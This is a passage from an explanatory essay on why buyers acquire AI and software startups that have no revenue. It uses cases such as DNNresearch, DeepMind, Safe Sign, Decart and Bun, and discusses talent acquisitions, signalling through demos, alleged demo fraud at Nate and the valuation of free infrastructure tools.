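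They formed the company in order to sell it. Hinton has said that companies pay for acquisitions and salaries out of different money, and that "one's 10 times bigger than the other", as quoted in TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a public conversation. The auction was in December 2012, during a machine learning conference at a casino in Lake Tahoe. 21CTO's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton* names the four bidders as Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a London AI startup that Google later bought. Each bid had to be at least $1 million higher than the last. The bids rose from $12 million to $44 million, and Google won.

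The $44 million figure comes from later accounts, because Google and the university did not disclose the price. That is almost $15 million a person, and Hinton was only going to work for Google part-time. Microsoft's head of research said around that time that experts in deep learning, the kind of AI the three worked on, could earn seven-figure salaries. At $2 million a year each, the three would have needed more than seven years to earn $44 million together.

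The bidders were paying mainly for the three researchers, whom they could not get elsewhere. The company had no profits to project, and its technology explains little of the price because the three had described their system in a research paper that all the bidders could read. Even a year later, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio estimated that there were only about 50 deep learning experts in the world, many of them still students, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). Each bidder also knew that if it lost, one of three competitors would employ the researchers. This resembles the simultaneous bidding in the Benkert model, in which the price includes what the losing bidder would have paid to avoid losing.

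In an ordinary auction, the final price shows roughly how much the second-highest bidder was willing to pay. But Hinton said in a December 2025 conversation with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that the sellers had chosen the winner in advance (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). If Hinton remembers this correctly after thirteen years, the other companies could not have won by bidding a little more, and their bids only raised what Google had to pay.

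The three were therefore worth at least $44 million to Google. Google or another bidder might have paid more, and the sellers may have given up a higher price to work where they wanted. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had attracted Hinton by offering the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. That chance was part of what Hinton received in the deal, so a bidder with less computing power would have needed to make up for it with more cash.

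DNNresearch is an encouraging example for founders but a poor guide for investors. Its sellers were the people the buyers wanted, so nobody could get them for less by going around the shareholders. With a startup that has venture investors and forty employees, a buyer could do that by hiring only the people it wants.

### Purchases made to stop a competing product

In a killer acquisition, the buyer closes the startup's project because it would have competed with the buyer's own. In the best-known estimate, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) concluded that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in the pharmaceutical industry were killer acquisitions. Even by the higher figure, more than nine in ten of them had some other purpose.

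There are good reasons not to apply this percentage to software. Researchers can check whether a drug overlaps with one the buyer already has by comparing what the drugs treat and how they work, and they can see whether development continues. Software products change too quickly for such neat comparisons, and buyers routinely close products when they only want the staff. After Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010, it shut the service down and gave the chief executive a new job. A study that counted closures would include that deal, even though Benkert and colleagues use it as an example of buying a company for its people.

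Closing a software product also gives the buyer less protection than closing a drug project, because patents can stop other companies from copying a drug, but another team can often write a program that does the same job. The original developers may even do it. Kim (2018), in *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions*, found that acquired workers who left were more likely than other departing workers to found companies, many of which looked like competitive threats to the buyer.

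This could make killer acquisitions less common in software than in drugs, since they achieve less. But a large platform may pay a lot to stop a small product from gaining users, because a product with enough users is hard to displace. The drug study can't show which effect is stronger. Such a buyer is plausible for a startup with no revenue only if the startup's product could take the buyer's customers. A free product can do that if people use it instead of something they would have paid for.

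### How long acquired staff stay

A buyer that pays for a team loses what it paid for if the team leaves. Kim used US census data on about 3,700 purchases of young technology companies between 1990 and 2011. The study compared 230,000 acquired workers with people the same buyers had hired normally in the same year, matching them by age, gender and earnings. In the calendar year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the normal hires. The gap narrowed later, but over three years the acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave.

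These figures exclude founders and very early employees, but including them gives similar results. They also exclude the roughly 10% of workers who never properly joined the buyer, so the full loss is larger. Kim argues that people who joined a startup often dislike working for a large company and, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their new employer. Acquired workers left more often when the startup's former employees had tended to move to other startups and the buyer's former employees had not. The data do not distinguish people who quit from people who were fired, but acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left, which suggests that firings do not explain most of the gap between the two groups.

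Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result using more than 30 million résumés and two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies. Acquired employees stayed an average of 1.75 years and comparable direct hires 3.1 years, according to the summary by Bar-Isaac and colleagues. The difference was greater for senior people and those with advanced degrees. Departures were most frequent in important executive, technical and sales jobs, so the people a buyer most wants are the hardest to keep. Stuart suggests that one reason is the payout from the sale, which gives employees enough money to leave and start something else.

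Buyers may keep more of the staff in small acquihires. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a study by Chatterji and Patro (2014) of 98 such acquisitions, in which the average deal involved about six workers and 90% stayed for more than a year. That study relied on press releases and internet searches, which may miss the deals that went badly. But a buyer may also take more care over six people it chose than over the whole staff of a company it bought for its product.

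Suppose a buyer pays $4.5 million for six engineers, or $750,000 each, on top of their normal salaries. The premium is about $240,000 per engineer per year if they stay for 3.1 years, and almost $430,000 if they stay for 1.75 years. A buyer that expects early departures should offer less for the team, unless it mainly wants to keep the engineers from a rival, in which case even a short stay may be useful.

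After Google bought DNNresearch, Hinton stayed for ten years, but Sutskever left in less than three to help found OpenAI, which became one of Google's main competitors.

Buyers can improve the odds that acquired staff stay. Kim's later paper, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap in turnover between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the founders stayed, when the workers had been at the startup longer, and when the buyer ran the startup as a separate unit. Buyers usually try to keep staff by paying them in shares that they receive over three or four years, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. This is good for the buyer and can be good for the staff, but it leaves less for investors if the buyer has a fixed budget for the deal. If a buyer sets aside $10 million for a team and spends $6 million of it on retention pay, the shareholders get only $4 million.

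## What a demonstration proves to a buyer

A startup with no paying customers usually relies on a demonstration, or demo, to convince a buyer. A demo is a working display of what the technology can do.

### From proof of concept to product

Suppose a startup is writing a program that reads commercial leases and finds the dates on which the rent can rise. It could offer a buyer several kinds of evidence:

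| Evidence | Example | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | The program finds the right dates in a dozen leases on an engineer's laptop | The method can work | How often it fails on other leases |
| Demonstration | The founder loads a lease in a meeting and the dates appear | What the program would be like to use | What happens with leases the founder did not choose |
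| Benchmark result | The program finds 91% of the dates in a public set of 500 leases | How it compares with other programs | Whether the buyer's leases are similar |
| Customer pilot | A property company tries it on its own leases for three months | How it copes with real work | Whether that company or any other would pay for it |
| Product | Any property company can subscribe and get support | The startup can deliver the same thing repeatedly | Whether sales will ever cover the costs |

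A proof of concept is a limited test showing that a method can work, before there is a product ready for customers. It can look exactly like a demo, which is meant to show an audience a success, but the startup runs a proof of concept to learn something and so needs to see the failures. A benchmark is a standard set of problems with known answers, and a good score means little if the startup used the same problems to develop its program.

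A demonstration proves more when the buyer picks the leases. A program that handles 70% of leases correctly will get three random ones right about a third of the time, but a founder who tests it beforehand can choose three that it gets right. If the buyer brings twenty leases of its own, the same program has less than a 0.1% chance of a perfect score. A perfect score is too strict a standard, though, since a program that is right 95% of the time would get all twenty right only 36% of the time.

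### When a demo separates strong teams from weak ones

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when this kind of evidence is informative. Employers can't see how productive a job applicant will be. They can learn something from a degree if productive people find it easier to get one, so that less productive people decide it isn't worth the effort. This holds in Spence's model even if studying makes nobody better at the job. Similarly, a buyer can learn about a team from a demo even if the buyer has no use for what it shows.

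Suppose a buyer would pay $30 million for a strong team and $5 million for a weak one, but can't tell them apart. Being taken for a strong team is then worth $25 million, and a demo separates the two kinds of team if

cost to a strong team < $25 million < cost to a weak team

A strong team might build the demo for $2 million, while a weak team would need $40 million for extra staff and failed attempts. The buyer can safely pay $30 million, because only the strong team would profit from building the demo at that price. If the demo cost every team the same amount, even a high cost wouldn't help the buyer tell them apart, because weak teams would have as much reason to build it as strong ones.

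Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software from plain instructions, have greatly reduced this difference for many kinds of software. Suppose they cut the cost to $100,000 for the strong team and $200,000 for the weak one. Both now build the demo. If a quarter of all teams are strong, a buyer who has seen only the demo should pay no more than the average value, $11.25 million. The strong team gets almost $19 million less than before. It still has to make a demo, because without one the buyer would assume it was weak and offer $5 million.

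If a demo is easy to build, the startup may also be worth less. If a weak team can reproduce the software in a week, the buyer's engineers probably can too, and buying the startup would save them little time. A demo remains good evidence when the hard part is something other than writing the code, such as a scientific result that nobody else has obtained.

### What a buyer can ask for instead

A buyer can ask for evidence that is still hard for weak teams to produce, most obviously results from a test on the buyer's own data. The startup has never seen that data, so it can't prepare for the test.

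Suppose that 95% of strong teams and 80% of weak teams can produce a polished demo, while 90% of strong teams and 10% of weak teams would pass a test on the buyer's data. As before, a quarter of teams are strong. Then 28% of teams with a polished demo are strong, and the average team with a polished demo is worth about $12 million. Among teams that pass the test, 75% are strong, and the average is almost $24 million. A strong team should therefore be glad to take the test, even though it has a one in ten chance of failing.

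The buyer can also run the software on its own machines with the internet disconnected, which would expose a program that secretly relies on human workers or another company's AI model. It can ask the engineers to change the program while it watches, to find out whether they understand code that an AI agent may have written. A pilot is better evidence than any of these tests, but it takes months, which a startup running out of cash may not have. Heavy use of a free product can also be evidence of a strong team, since a weak one will find it hard to get thousands of developers to depend on its software.

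Startups have a good reason to resist some of these requests. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge the value of information until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A startup that hands over its code and explains its methods risks giving them away for free. A demo lets it show the result and keep the method secret. As a compromise, the buyer can send its test data to the startup and get the answers back, but it can't see how the startup produced them.

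### DeepMind's Atari program

DeepMind, the London AI startup that had bid for DNNresearch, was itself for sale a year later. It was four years old and had about 50 employees and no commercial product when Google bought it in January 2014, according to Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*. Its first backers had put in very little. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature on the two companies, reports that DeepMind initially raised £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from the investor Peter Thiel. By the time of the sale it had raised about $50 million in all, according to a news report cited by Braun, in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*

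DeepMind's main public evidence was a paper from December 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues) described a program that learned to play seven Atari 2600 games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, without being told the rules. The program received only the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible actions.

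The program learned by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A neural network took in the last four images, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and estimated how many points each action would eventually lead to, giving less weight to points far in the future. The program acted at random at first, but over the first million frames it shifted to choosing the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten. To improve the estimates, the training algorithm compared each estimate with the points that followed immediately plus the best estimate for the next screen, then adjusted the network to reduce the difference. It did this on random samples of earlier play because consecutive screens are too similar to learn from efficiently.

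The program outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The researchers used the same network design and settings for every game, so the paper was much better evidence of a general method than a program written specially for Pong would have been.

The paper left open whether the method would work on other games or on anything a company could sell. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a few Atari games proved difficult and that a paper reporting success on 57 games came out only in 2020. The textbook is also an example of how later accounts can exaggerate a demonstration. It credits the 2013 program with human-level play on six games, but six is the number on which Mnih and colleagues reported beating earlier programs.

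### What Google paid for

Google confirmed that it bought DeepMind but did not confirm the price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), citing other reports, put it at $400 million to $500 million. Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) reported more than $500 million. *DeepMind and Google* gives $600 million, and The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* gives $650 million.

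According to *DeepMind and Google*, the early investors earned a return of 5,000%, or about 50 times their money. On £2 million, that is roughly £100 million, a little over a quarter of a $600 million price. That is a believable share for early investors to hold after later rounds.

The Atari program is a poor explanation for a price this high. Google could have read the paper and used the method for free. Braun, a machine learning researcher writing just after the sale, found the demo technically impressive but close to the published state of the art. The timing also counts against this explanation. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the deal, and the paper appeared only in December. Google may have seen results privately before then, but the public demo can't have started the talks.

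DeepMind's team explains more of the price than its demonstration does. Braun guessed that only a few hundred people in the world had mastered the technology at this level, and thought that hiring 50 of them at once could justify a price of about $500 million. That would be $10 million a person, compared with almost $15 million at DNNresearch. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes a Re/code report that also described the deal as largely a talent acquisition.

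But a scarce team can still sell cheaply if only one company is bidding. The Spectator's review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a recent book about Hassabis, describes a bidding war between Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders. Another review of the book, titled *Book review*, reports that Facebook offered more than Google and that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down. Braun had heard in 2014 that the Facebook talks failed, perhaps because Facebook wanted only a few of the researchers. Mallaby's version is probably more reliable than conference gossip, but in both versions DeepMind talked to a company besides Google.

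Google most likely wanted the team and paid a high price because Facebook was competing for it. The Atari work helped by showing that these researchers could produce something together, which their individual reputations could not prove. An investor hoping to repeat the DeepMind sale with a good demo would therefore also need a rare team and at least two rich bidders.

If Facebook did offer more, Google made up the difference with other terms. DeepMind stayed in London and was supposed to operate as a separate entity, with access to Google's money and computers. Efrati reported at the time that Google also agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology.

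The ethics board did not give DeepMind lasting outside oversight. In 2021, The Verge summarized a Wall Street Journal report that a separate board, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. It was unclear what had happened to the original board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had operational autonomy and the full support of Google's parent company. Sellers still have reason to be wary of accepting promises like this in place of cash, because they receive cash when the sale closes, but the buyer then owns the company and has much more power over whether to keep its promises.

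### The sale of Safe Sign Technologies

Safe Sign Technologies, a British startup that developed AI models for legal work, is a smaller and more recent case. Its founder, Kardos-Nyheim, describes it in *I sold my startup for millions without a single dollar in revenue* (2026). He started the company while training as a lawyer, and its first product, a legal service for consumers, attracted no investors. After raising enough to survive, mostly from North America, he stopped pursuing early revenue and focused entirely on building a model. He repeatedly told investors that the company would have no meaningful revenue for a long time, and most lost interest.

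The model then did well in the company's own tests. Kardos-Nyheim sent the results to the venture arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and software, and says it replied within minutes. Thomson Reuters later bought the company, which had never sold a subscription. He says the sale came twenty months after he founded the company and was the first time in 174 years that Thomson Reuters had bought a company without revenue.

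The buyer's account supports most of this. Joel Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, told Legal IT Insider that Safe Sign had no customers and had worked only on its technology. But Thomson Reuters (2024) dates the founding to February 2022, thirty months before it announced the purchase in August 2024. Anyone planning a similar company would need enough investor money to cover the extra ten months. Kardos-Nyheim says Safe Sign had effectively run out of cash on many nights.

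Thomson Reuters also said that its own "internal assessment" had found industry-leading performance on a number of evaluations in specialized fields. It was well placed to judge, since it had been researching legal models for at least eighteen months and owned a large collection of legal text. But it did not publish the evaluations, and the assessment could have been anything from a new test to a careful reading of Safe Sign's results. Kardos-Nyheim himself now argues that any claim about a model passing an exam depends on how good the exam is.

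Thomson Reuters wanted Safe Sign's team as well as its models. *Five Reasons I'm Thrilled Safe Sign Technologies Is Joining Thomson Reuters* (Hron, 2024) describes the company's two legal models as early-stage and puts as much weight on the team's expertise and academic connections. Fifteen people joined, including Jonathan Schwarz, a former DeepMind researcher who had become co-founder and chief scientist in late 2023 and who, according to Thomson Reuters, led the work on the models. Hron expected the purchase to speed up work that Thomson Reuters was already doing. The test results were therefore evidence about the team as well as the technology, and the buyer could understand them and already had a use for both.

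Thomson Reuters did not announce the price. Kardos-Nyheim calls it "a sum that changed lives," which could be true for the founders even if the investors made only a modest return. The sale shows that a startup can find a buyer without revenue, but not that Safe Sign was a good investment for a venture fund.

### Staging and audience

Joseph Lampel, in *Show-and-Tell* (2001), calls product demonstrations technological dramas, which developers stage to win support for a technology while its value is still uncertain. The developer chooses the setting, the task and what to keep out of sight. The sociologist Claude Rosental argues in *The Demonstration Society* (2021) that researchers use demos not only to prove and persuade but also to find partners, negotiate for money and learn from an audience's reactions.

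Games suited DeepMind because anyone can watch a score go up. Kopytoff, writing for business readers, presented DeepMind's game-playing program as a look at the company's progress, while Braun, who knew the field, thought other researchers were not far behind. A table of scores on legal questions would have been duller to watch, but Safe Sign only had to convince one company with its own research staff.

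A startup that hopes to be bought may need different demos for investors and buyers. Investors may want to see what the technology could become. The buyer's engineers are more likely to ask where it fails, and a founder who has only practiced showing what works will have trouble answering.

### Where selective display becomes fraud

Every demo is selective, and rehearsing one or choosing a good example is not dishonest. Mnih and colleagues reported on only seven games, but they named them and explained that they had simplified the scoring during training, so readers could tell what the result covered. Having people do work that software will do later is not fraud either. Startups often begin this way to learn whether customers want a service, and a founder who explains this to investors is not deceiving them.

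US securities law prohibits lying to investors about facts that would matter to their decision, and leaving out facts when that makes a statement misleading. A demo can break this rule even if everything in it is real. *The First Real Test* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a promotional video by the truck maker Nikola in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces this law, the truck was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

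Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any online store automatically. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI did this, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all of the early orders by hand. He allegedly kept engineers on standby during demos to make sure that test purchases went through, and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those investors' orders quickly.

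One investor's employee did much of what a careful buyer should do, buying something through Nate's app and asking how often a human had to step in. Saniger allegedly replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and the investor put in $4 million. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a round of about $34 million, a Nate employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero." Nate shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

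The test purchase failed as a check because the investor could see only the result, which is the same whether a person or a program places the order. Nate's internal records would have shown which it was. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard of automation figures and called the data a trade secret. A startup can disclose how often its software works without disclosing how it works, so a buyer should be suspicious of one that refuses, even though honest founders also have secrets to protect.

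Nobody has proved these allegations in court. Saniger pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud in December 2025 and was free on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel said the criminal case and the SEC's civil case were both in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case set for November 5. The firm, which defends clients in cases like these, called it the first case over claims about AI to head toward trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would give founders a clearer idea of how much a demo can leave out.

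## Free infrastructure that buyers come to depend on

Software that makes chips run more efficiently, or that other programs need in order to run, is hard to demo because an audience can't see it working. Some startups get around this by offering a free or showy product whose main business purpose is to prove the worth of the technical layer beneath it. Such a product can be called an infrastructure demonstration, though this is a description rather than an established term.

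Some of these products, like the AI-generated game that Decart released in 2024, are eye-catching applications that would be too slow or expensive without the startup's own technology. Others, like Bun, are free tools that spread among developers until a large company relies on them.

### Decart's AI-generated game

Decart, an Israeli startup founded in 2023, makes software that gets more work out of the chips that run AI models. In autumn 2024 it released Oasis, a free game that looks like Minecraft. In place of a game engine, Oasis uses an AI model that Decart trained on recordings of Minecraft to generate each frame of video in response to the player's key presses and mouse movements. More than a million people tried it in about three days, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies.

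The first version ran at 20 frames per second, so the model had 50 milliseconds to produce each frame. Video models of this type usually needed many seconds of computing for one second of video. Even players who knew nothing about chips could therefore see that Decart had made its model run unusually fast. But Decart might have achieved that speed at a high cost, by giving each player a lot of hardware, so a buyer interested in efficiency would still have to measure it.

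Decart described Oasis as "mainly a showcase" for real-time AI generation, in a post that TechSpot quotes. But Decart's chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, told Garfinkle (2025), in *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, that he wanted to build an app with a billion users and a company worth a trillion dollars. Neither goal suggests he was planning an early sale.

Decart also had revenue before it had its game, Oasis. *Partnering with Decart*, by Sequoia Capital, which led the seed round, says the founders first built a successful business selling their efficiency software to companies, then used the same technology for Oasis. In December 2024, Decart said the software was bringing in "millions in revenue" and the company was profitable, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024). By August 2025, it had raised $153 million in eleven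 months and spent less than $10 million of its investors' money.

Decart has since begun charging developers by the second to use its video models, and in June 2026 it started selling autonomous-vehicle developers a version of Oasis that simulates driving. When it raised another $300 million in May 2026, it reported "significant revenue" from licensing its efficiency software to cloud providers and AI labs. The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M to put a real-time world model* points out that Decart gave no figure and did not name the large cloud companies using the software. Contrary Research estimates revenue of $1 million to $10 million at the time of the August 2025 round. Even at the top of that range, the $3.1 billion valuation was about 300 times revenue, so investors were paying mostly for Decart's potential.

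*Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion* (Doan, Gould and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later Anthropic was in talks to buy Decart for about that price. Anthropic wanted Decart's efficiency software, which could help its existing chips serve more customers, and planned to put Decart's staff in the group that runs its models. One person familiar with the talks told Doan and colleagues that Decart's ability to alter live video instantly was a sign of high-quality infrastructure talent. An infrastructure demonstration is supposed to show a buyer that the engineers are good, even when, as here, the buyer has little use for the video effects themselves.

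A $6 billion sale would have earned investors who bought shares in October 2024, when Decart's valuation was just over $100 million, nearly 50 times their money after dilution in the later rounds. But Anthropic inspected the company and dropped the deal in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic has walked away from its $6bn Decart deal, Bloomberg reports* notes that nobody involved has explained whether the problem was the price or something Anthropic found. The two companies were still considering other ways to work together, and if Anthropic could license the software, it would get much of the benefit without buying the company.

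The failed deal was especially costly because Decart had turned down a higher offer from Nvidia. According to Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026), the founders and shareholders preferred to take Anthropic's shares before its IPO. Nvidia then bought Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Globes reported doubts that Nvidia would make another purchase on the scale Decart wanted. Decart still had other options, including reported talks with Amazon, which was already a customer.

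### How a free tool can lead to an offer

A free tool reaches a buyer more slowly than a viral game, usually in five steps:

1. A startup releases a tool as open source, which means that anyone may read, use and change the code.
2. Developers adopt it, because trying it costs nothing and needs no approval from a purchasing department.
3. A large company builds the tool into a product that it sells.
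4. The company now has a problem if the startup neglects the tool, runs out of money or sells itself to a rival.
5. The company offers to buy the startup.

It may seem odd to pay for a tool that is already free. The company's exposure explains part of the price, but usually a small part. Suppose a company sells a coding product that depends on a free tool. If the startup stopped maintaining the tool, the company could switch to another one, at a cost of $12 million in engineering and delays. It could also take a copy of the code and maintain that itself for $8 million. It would choose the copy, so if there is a 25% chance of losing the startup's support, the expected cost is $2 million. In general,

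value of removing the exposure = p × the smaller of S and M

where p is the chance of losing support, S is the cost of switching and M is the cost of maintaining a copy.

Even if the startup were certain to close, the company should pay no more than $8 million to prevent it, and a sale at that price would barely interest a venture fund. The rest of the price has to come from what the company can gain by directing the work of the tool's developers. If they could improve the coding product enough to add $40 million of profit, the startup would be worth $42 million to this buyer.

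A company that depends on a startup's free code has more reason to buy the startup when only the original developers understand the code, or when the company's own product is growing so fast that any delay is expensive. A sale to a rival could also hurt the company more than the startup closing would. The rival could move the developers to other work or release future versions under a stricter license, though it could not withdraw code already released. The company may therefore buy the startup partly to keep a rival from buying it.

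### Bun's route to Anthropic

Bun started as a distraction from a browser game that Jarred Sumner was building in 2021. He had to wait 45 seconds to test each change, so he set about fixing the delay and never went back to the game, as he recounts in Bun's announcement of its sale.

JavaScript is the main programming language of web pages, and a runtime is a program that runs it outside a browser. Most developers used a runtime called Node.js, along with separate tools for installing other people's code, testing their programs and packaging them for release. Bun did all of these jobs faster and in one program. After Sumner released the first version in July 2022, 20,000 people starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week.

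The venture firm Kleiner Perkins then led a $7 million seed round. Its *Celebrating Bun* (2025) describes developers' excitement and praises Sumner's technical vision. Khosla Ventures led a $19 million Series A after Bun released version 1.0 in September 2023, and the team grew to 14 people. Companies such as X and Midjourney began using Bun in their services.

None of this brought in any money. When people asked how Bun would become a business, the usual answer was that it would eventually build a cloud hosting service, which it never did. The plan was vague, but it means that Bun's investors may not have been counting on an acquisition. They may have been making the more ordinary bet that a company with a popular free product would find a way to charge for something. Neither Sumner nor Kleiner Perkins describes an acquisition as the original plan.

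The use that led to the sale appeared only in late 2024, when AI coding tools became good enough for everyday work. Bun can pack a JavaScript program into a single file that runs without Bun or Node.js installed. Developers of several coding agents adopted this convenient way to distribute them, including Anthropic for Claude Code. "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks," Sumner wrote. Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public in May 2025, and six months later it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Anthropic's announcement of the purchase.

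For several months before the sale, Bun's team gave priority to problems that the Claude Code team reported, without charge. But Anthropic had no guarantee that this would continue. Sumner discussed joining Anthropic on a four-hour walk with a member of the Claude Code team and in about three more conversations, then had the same discussion with many of Anthropic's competitors. One of them could have ended up employing the people who maintained part of Anthropic's billion-dollar product.

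Bun also didn't need to sell soon. It could wait for a better price or build the hosting service after all, because it had more than four years of runway and its use was growing. Developers downloaded it 7.2 million times in October 2025, 25% more than in September. If each of its 14 people cost $300,000 a year, four years of runway would be about $17 million, nearly two-thirds of the money it had raised.

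Anthropic announced its acquisition of Bun in December 2025, saying it would make Claude Code faster and more stable. Its chief product officer praised the Bun team's technical excellence. Because the code was free, Anthropic must have been paying mainly for the developers and for control over their future work.

Sumner sold partly because he no longer believed in the hosting plan. Coding agents were changing software development so quickly that following the usual path felt wrong to him, and he expected Anthropic to win. He also wanted to spare Bun's users a venture-backed startup's attempts to make money from them.

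### What Bun's investors earned

Nobody has published the price Anthropic paid for Bun, so the investors' return is unknown. Estimating it would also require knowing how much of Bun the investors owned, how much of the price Anthropic set aside to retain staff, and whether it paid in cash or its own shares.

Suppose each round sold a fifth of the company, as in the earlier examples. The seed investors would have owned 16% after the Series A, and the Series A investors 20%. With standard liquidation preferences and no retention pay, they would have received the following:

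| Sale price | Seed investors receive | Multiple of $7 million | Series A investors receive | Multiple of $19 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $7 million | 1.0 | $19 million | 1.0 |
| $100 million | $16 million | 2.3 | $20 million | 1.1 |
| $400 million | $64 million | 9.1 | $80 million | 4.2 |
| $1 billion | $160 million | 22.9 | $200 million | 10.5 |

The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid $400 million for another team of fewer than ten people, so the same price here would not be absurd, but that deal is weak evidence of what Anthropic paid for this team.

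With a long runway, investors had little reason to approve a sale that only returned their $26 million, which suggests that the price was well above that. But investors sometimes accept a poor offer when the founder wants to leave, and Sumner clearly wanted to join Anthropic.

If Anthropic paid in shares, investors' returns also depend on how those shares performed after the sale. Anthropic's record IPO came eleven months later, and investors who had received shares and kept them could have made much more than the sale price implied, but this would reflect Anthropic's success more than Bun's. Bun's sale proves that a startup with no revenue can attract a buyer with a free tool, but it can't show whether funding such a startup is profitable.

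### Why TensorZero closed

TensorZero also gave developers free open-source tools, but it closed without finding a buyer. Its software passed an application's requests to AI models from different companies, switched to another model if one failed, and recorded the results so that developers could improve the application.

The company started in January 2024 and raised $7.3 million that year, most of it before the software had any users. According to its chief executive, investors backed it for the founders' background and vision, and for the small chance that it would become the next Databricks, a very large data company. They apparently hoped for a big independent business more than a sale.

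In June 2026 TensorZero wound down with more than half of the money unspent. The chief executive said the main reason was that an open-source company has to create two things people want, first a free tool and then something it can charge for. The AI market also moved so quickly that a startup could easily make a mistake and fall behind.

For investors, this was better than an ordinary failure. More than $3.65 million was left, and investors' liquidation preference normally gives them first claim on whatever remains after the bills. They may have recovered around half of their investment. The example in the second section assumed that closure returns nothing, which is too pessimistic when a founder stops early.

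TensorZero failed despite heavy use. It handled tens of trillions of tokens (the pieces of words that AI models process) a month, much of it from a couple of very large users. Those users could replace TensorZero fairly easily, so they did not depend on it in the way that is supposed to produce an offer. Other free programs did similar jobs, and an engineer with a coding agent could write a basic version of the part that passes requests to models. In the formula above, S and M were both small, so even heavy use gave a buyer little reason to pay.

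Bun was much harder to replace. A runtime has to run many different existing programs correctly, and Bun's developers had spent years making it compatible with software written for Node.js. Anthropic also shipped Bun inside every copy of Claude Code, so a bug in Bun could reach millions of Anthropic's users.

TensorZero and Bun also had different likely buyers. TensorZero helped developers switch between AI models, and the companies that sell those models would rather developers didn't switch. If OpenAI had bought TensorZero, developers might reasonably have doubted that it would treat Anthropic's models fairly. Bun had no such conflict, because it made Anthropic's product work better and would have done the same for a competitor's.

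Luck also played a part. When Kleiner Perkins invested in Bun in 2022, nobody could have known that a JavaScript runtime would become part of a billion-dollar AI product three years later. Bun had raised more money than TensorZero and survived until the opportunity came. At the seed stage, an investor would have found it hard to predict which of the two companies would sell.

### Building the layer instead of buying it

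The usual objection to investing in free AI infrastructure is that model and cloud companies can build it themselves. Older infrastructure, such as databases and web servers, settled into common standards that independent companies could build on. AI models still differ in price, features and programming interfaces, all of which keep changing. A startup that connects them must keep up with every change, while a model company can add the same feature to its own service and give it away.

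Coding agents strengthen this objection. Sumner mentioned that the GitHub account with the most accepted changes to Bun was by then a Claude Code bot, which mostly fixed bugs. If an agent could do that much of the work in 2025, Anthropic could have considered maintaining its own copy of Bun with fewer people. Agents have improved a lot since then, so it has probably become even easier for a buyer to do without a startup's developers.

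Yet large companies with excellent engineers still buy startups. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI said it had built its own software to speed up Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Two days later it announced that it was buying Pierre Computer Company, a startup that stores code written by AI agents and whose products also work with Git. The Pierre team will help OpenAI make this kind of work more efficient, according to *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI could evidently build such tools itself, but still thought it worth paying for a team that had already built some.

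In June 2026 the chip company Qualcomm agreed to pay much more, $4 billion, for Modular, whose software helps AI models run efficiently on different makes of chip. Investors had valued Modular at $1.6 billion nine months earlier, according to Contrary Research. Both Modular and Decart work on reducing the cost of computing, and even a small reduction is valuable to a company with a large enough bill. If an AI company spends $20 billion a year on computing, software that saves 5% is worth $1 billion a year. A tool that saves developers some time is unlikely to be worth as much to any single buyer.

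The objection is therefore most serious for simple software that connects a model company's products to other systems, because the model company can copy it quickly and benefits from controlling it. The objection is weaker for software that took years to get right.

### What happened to users after the sales

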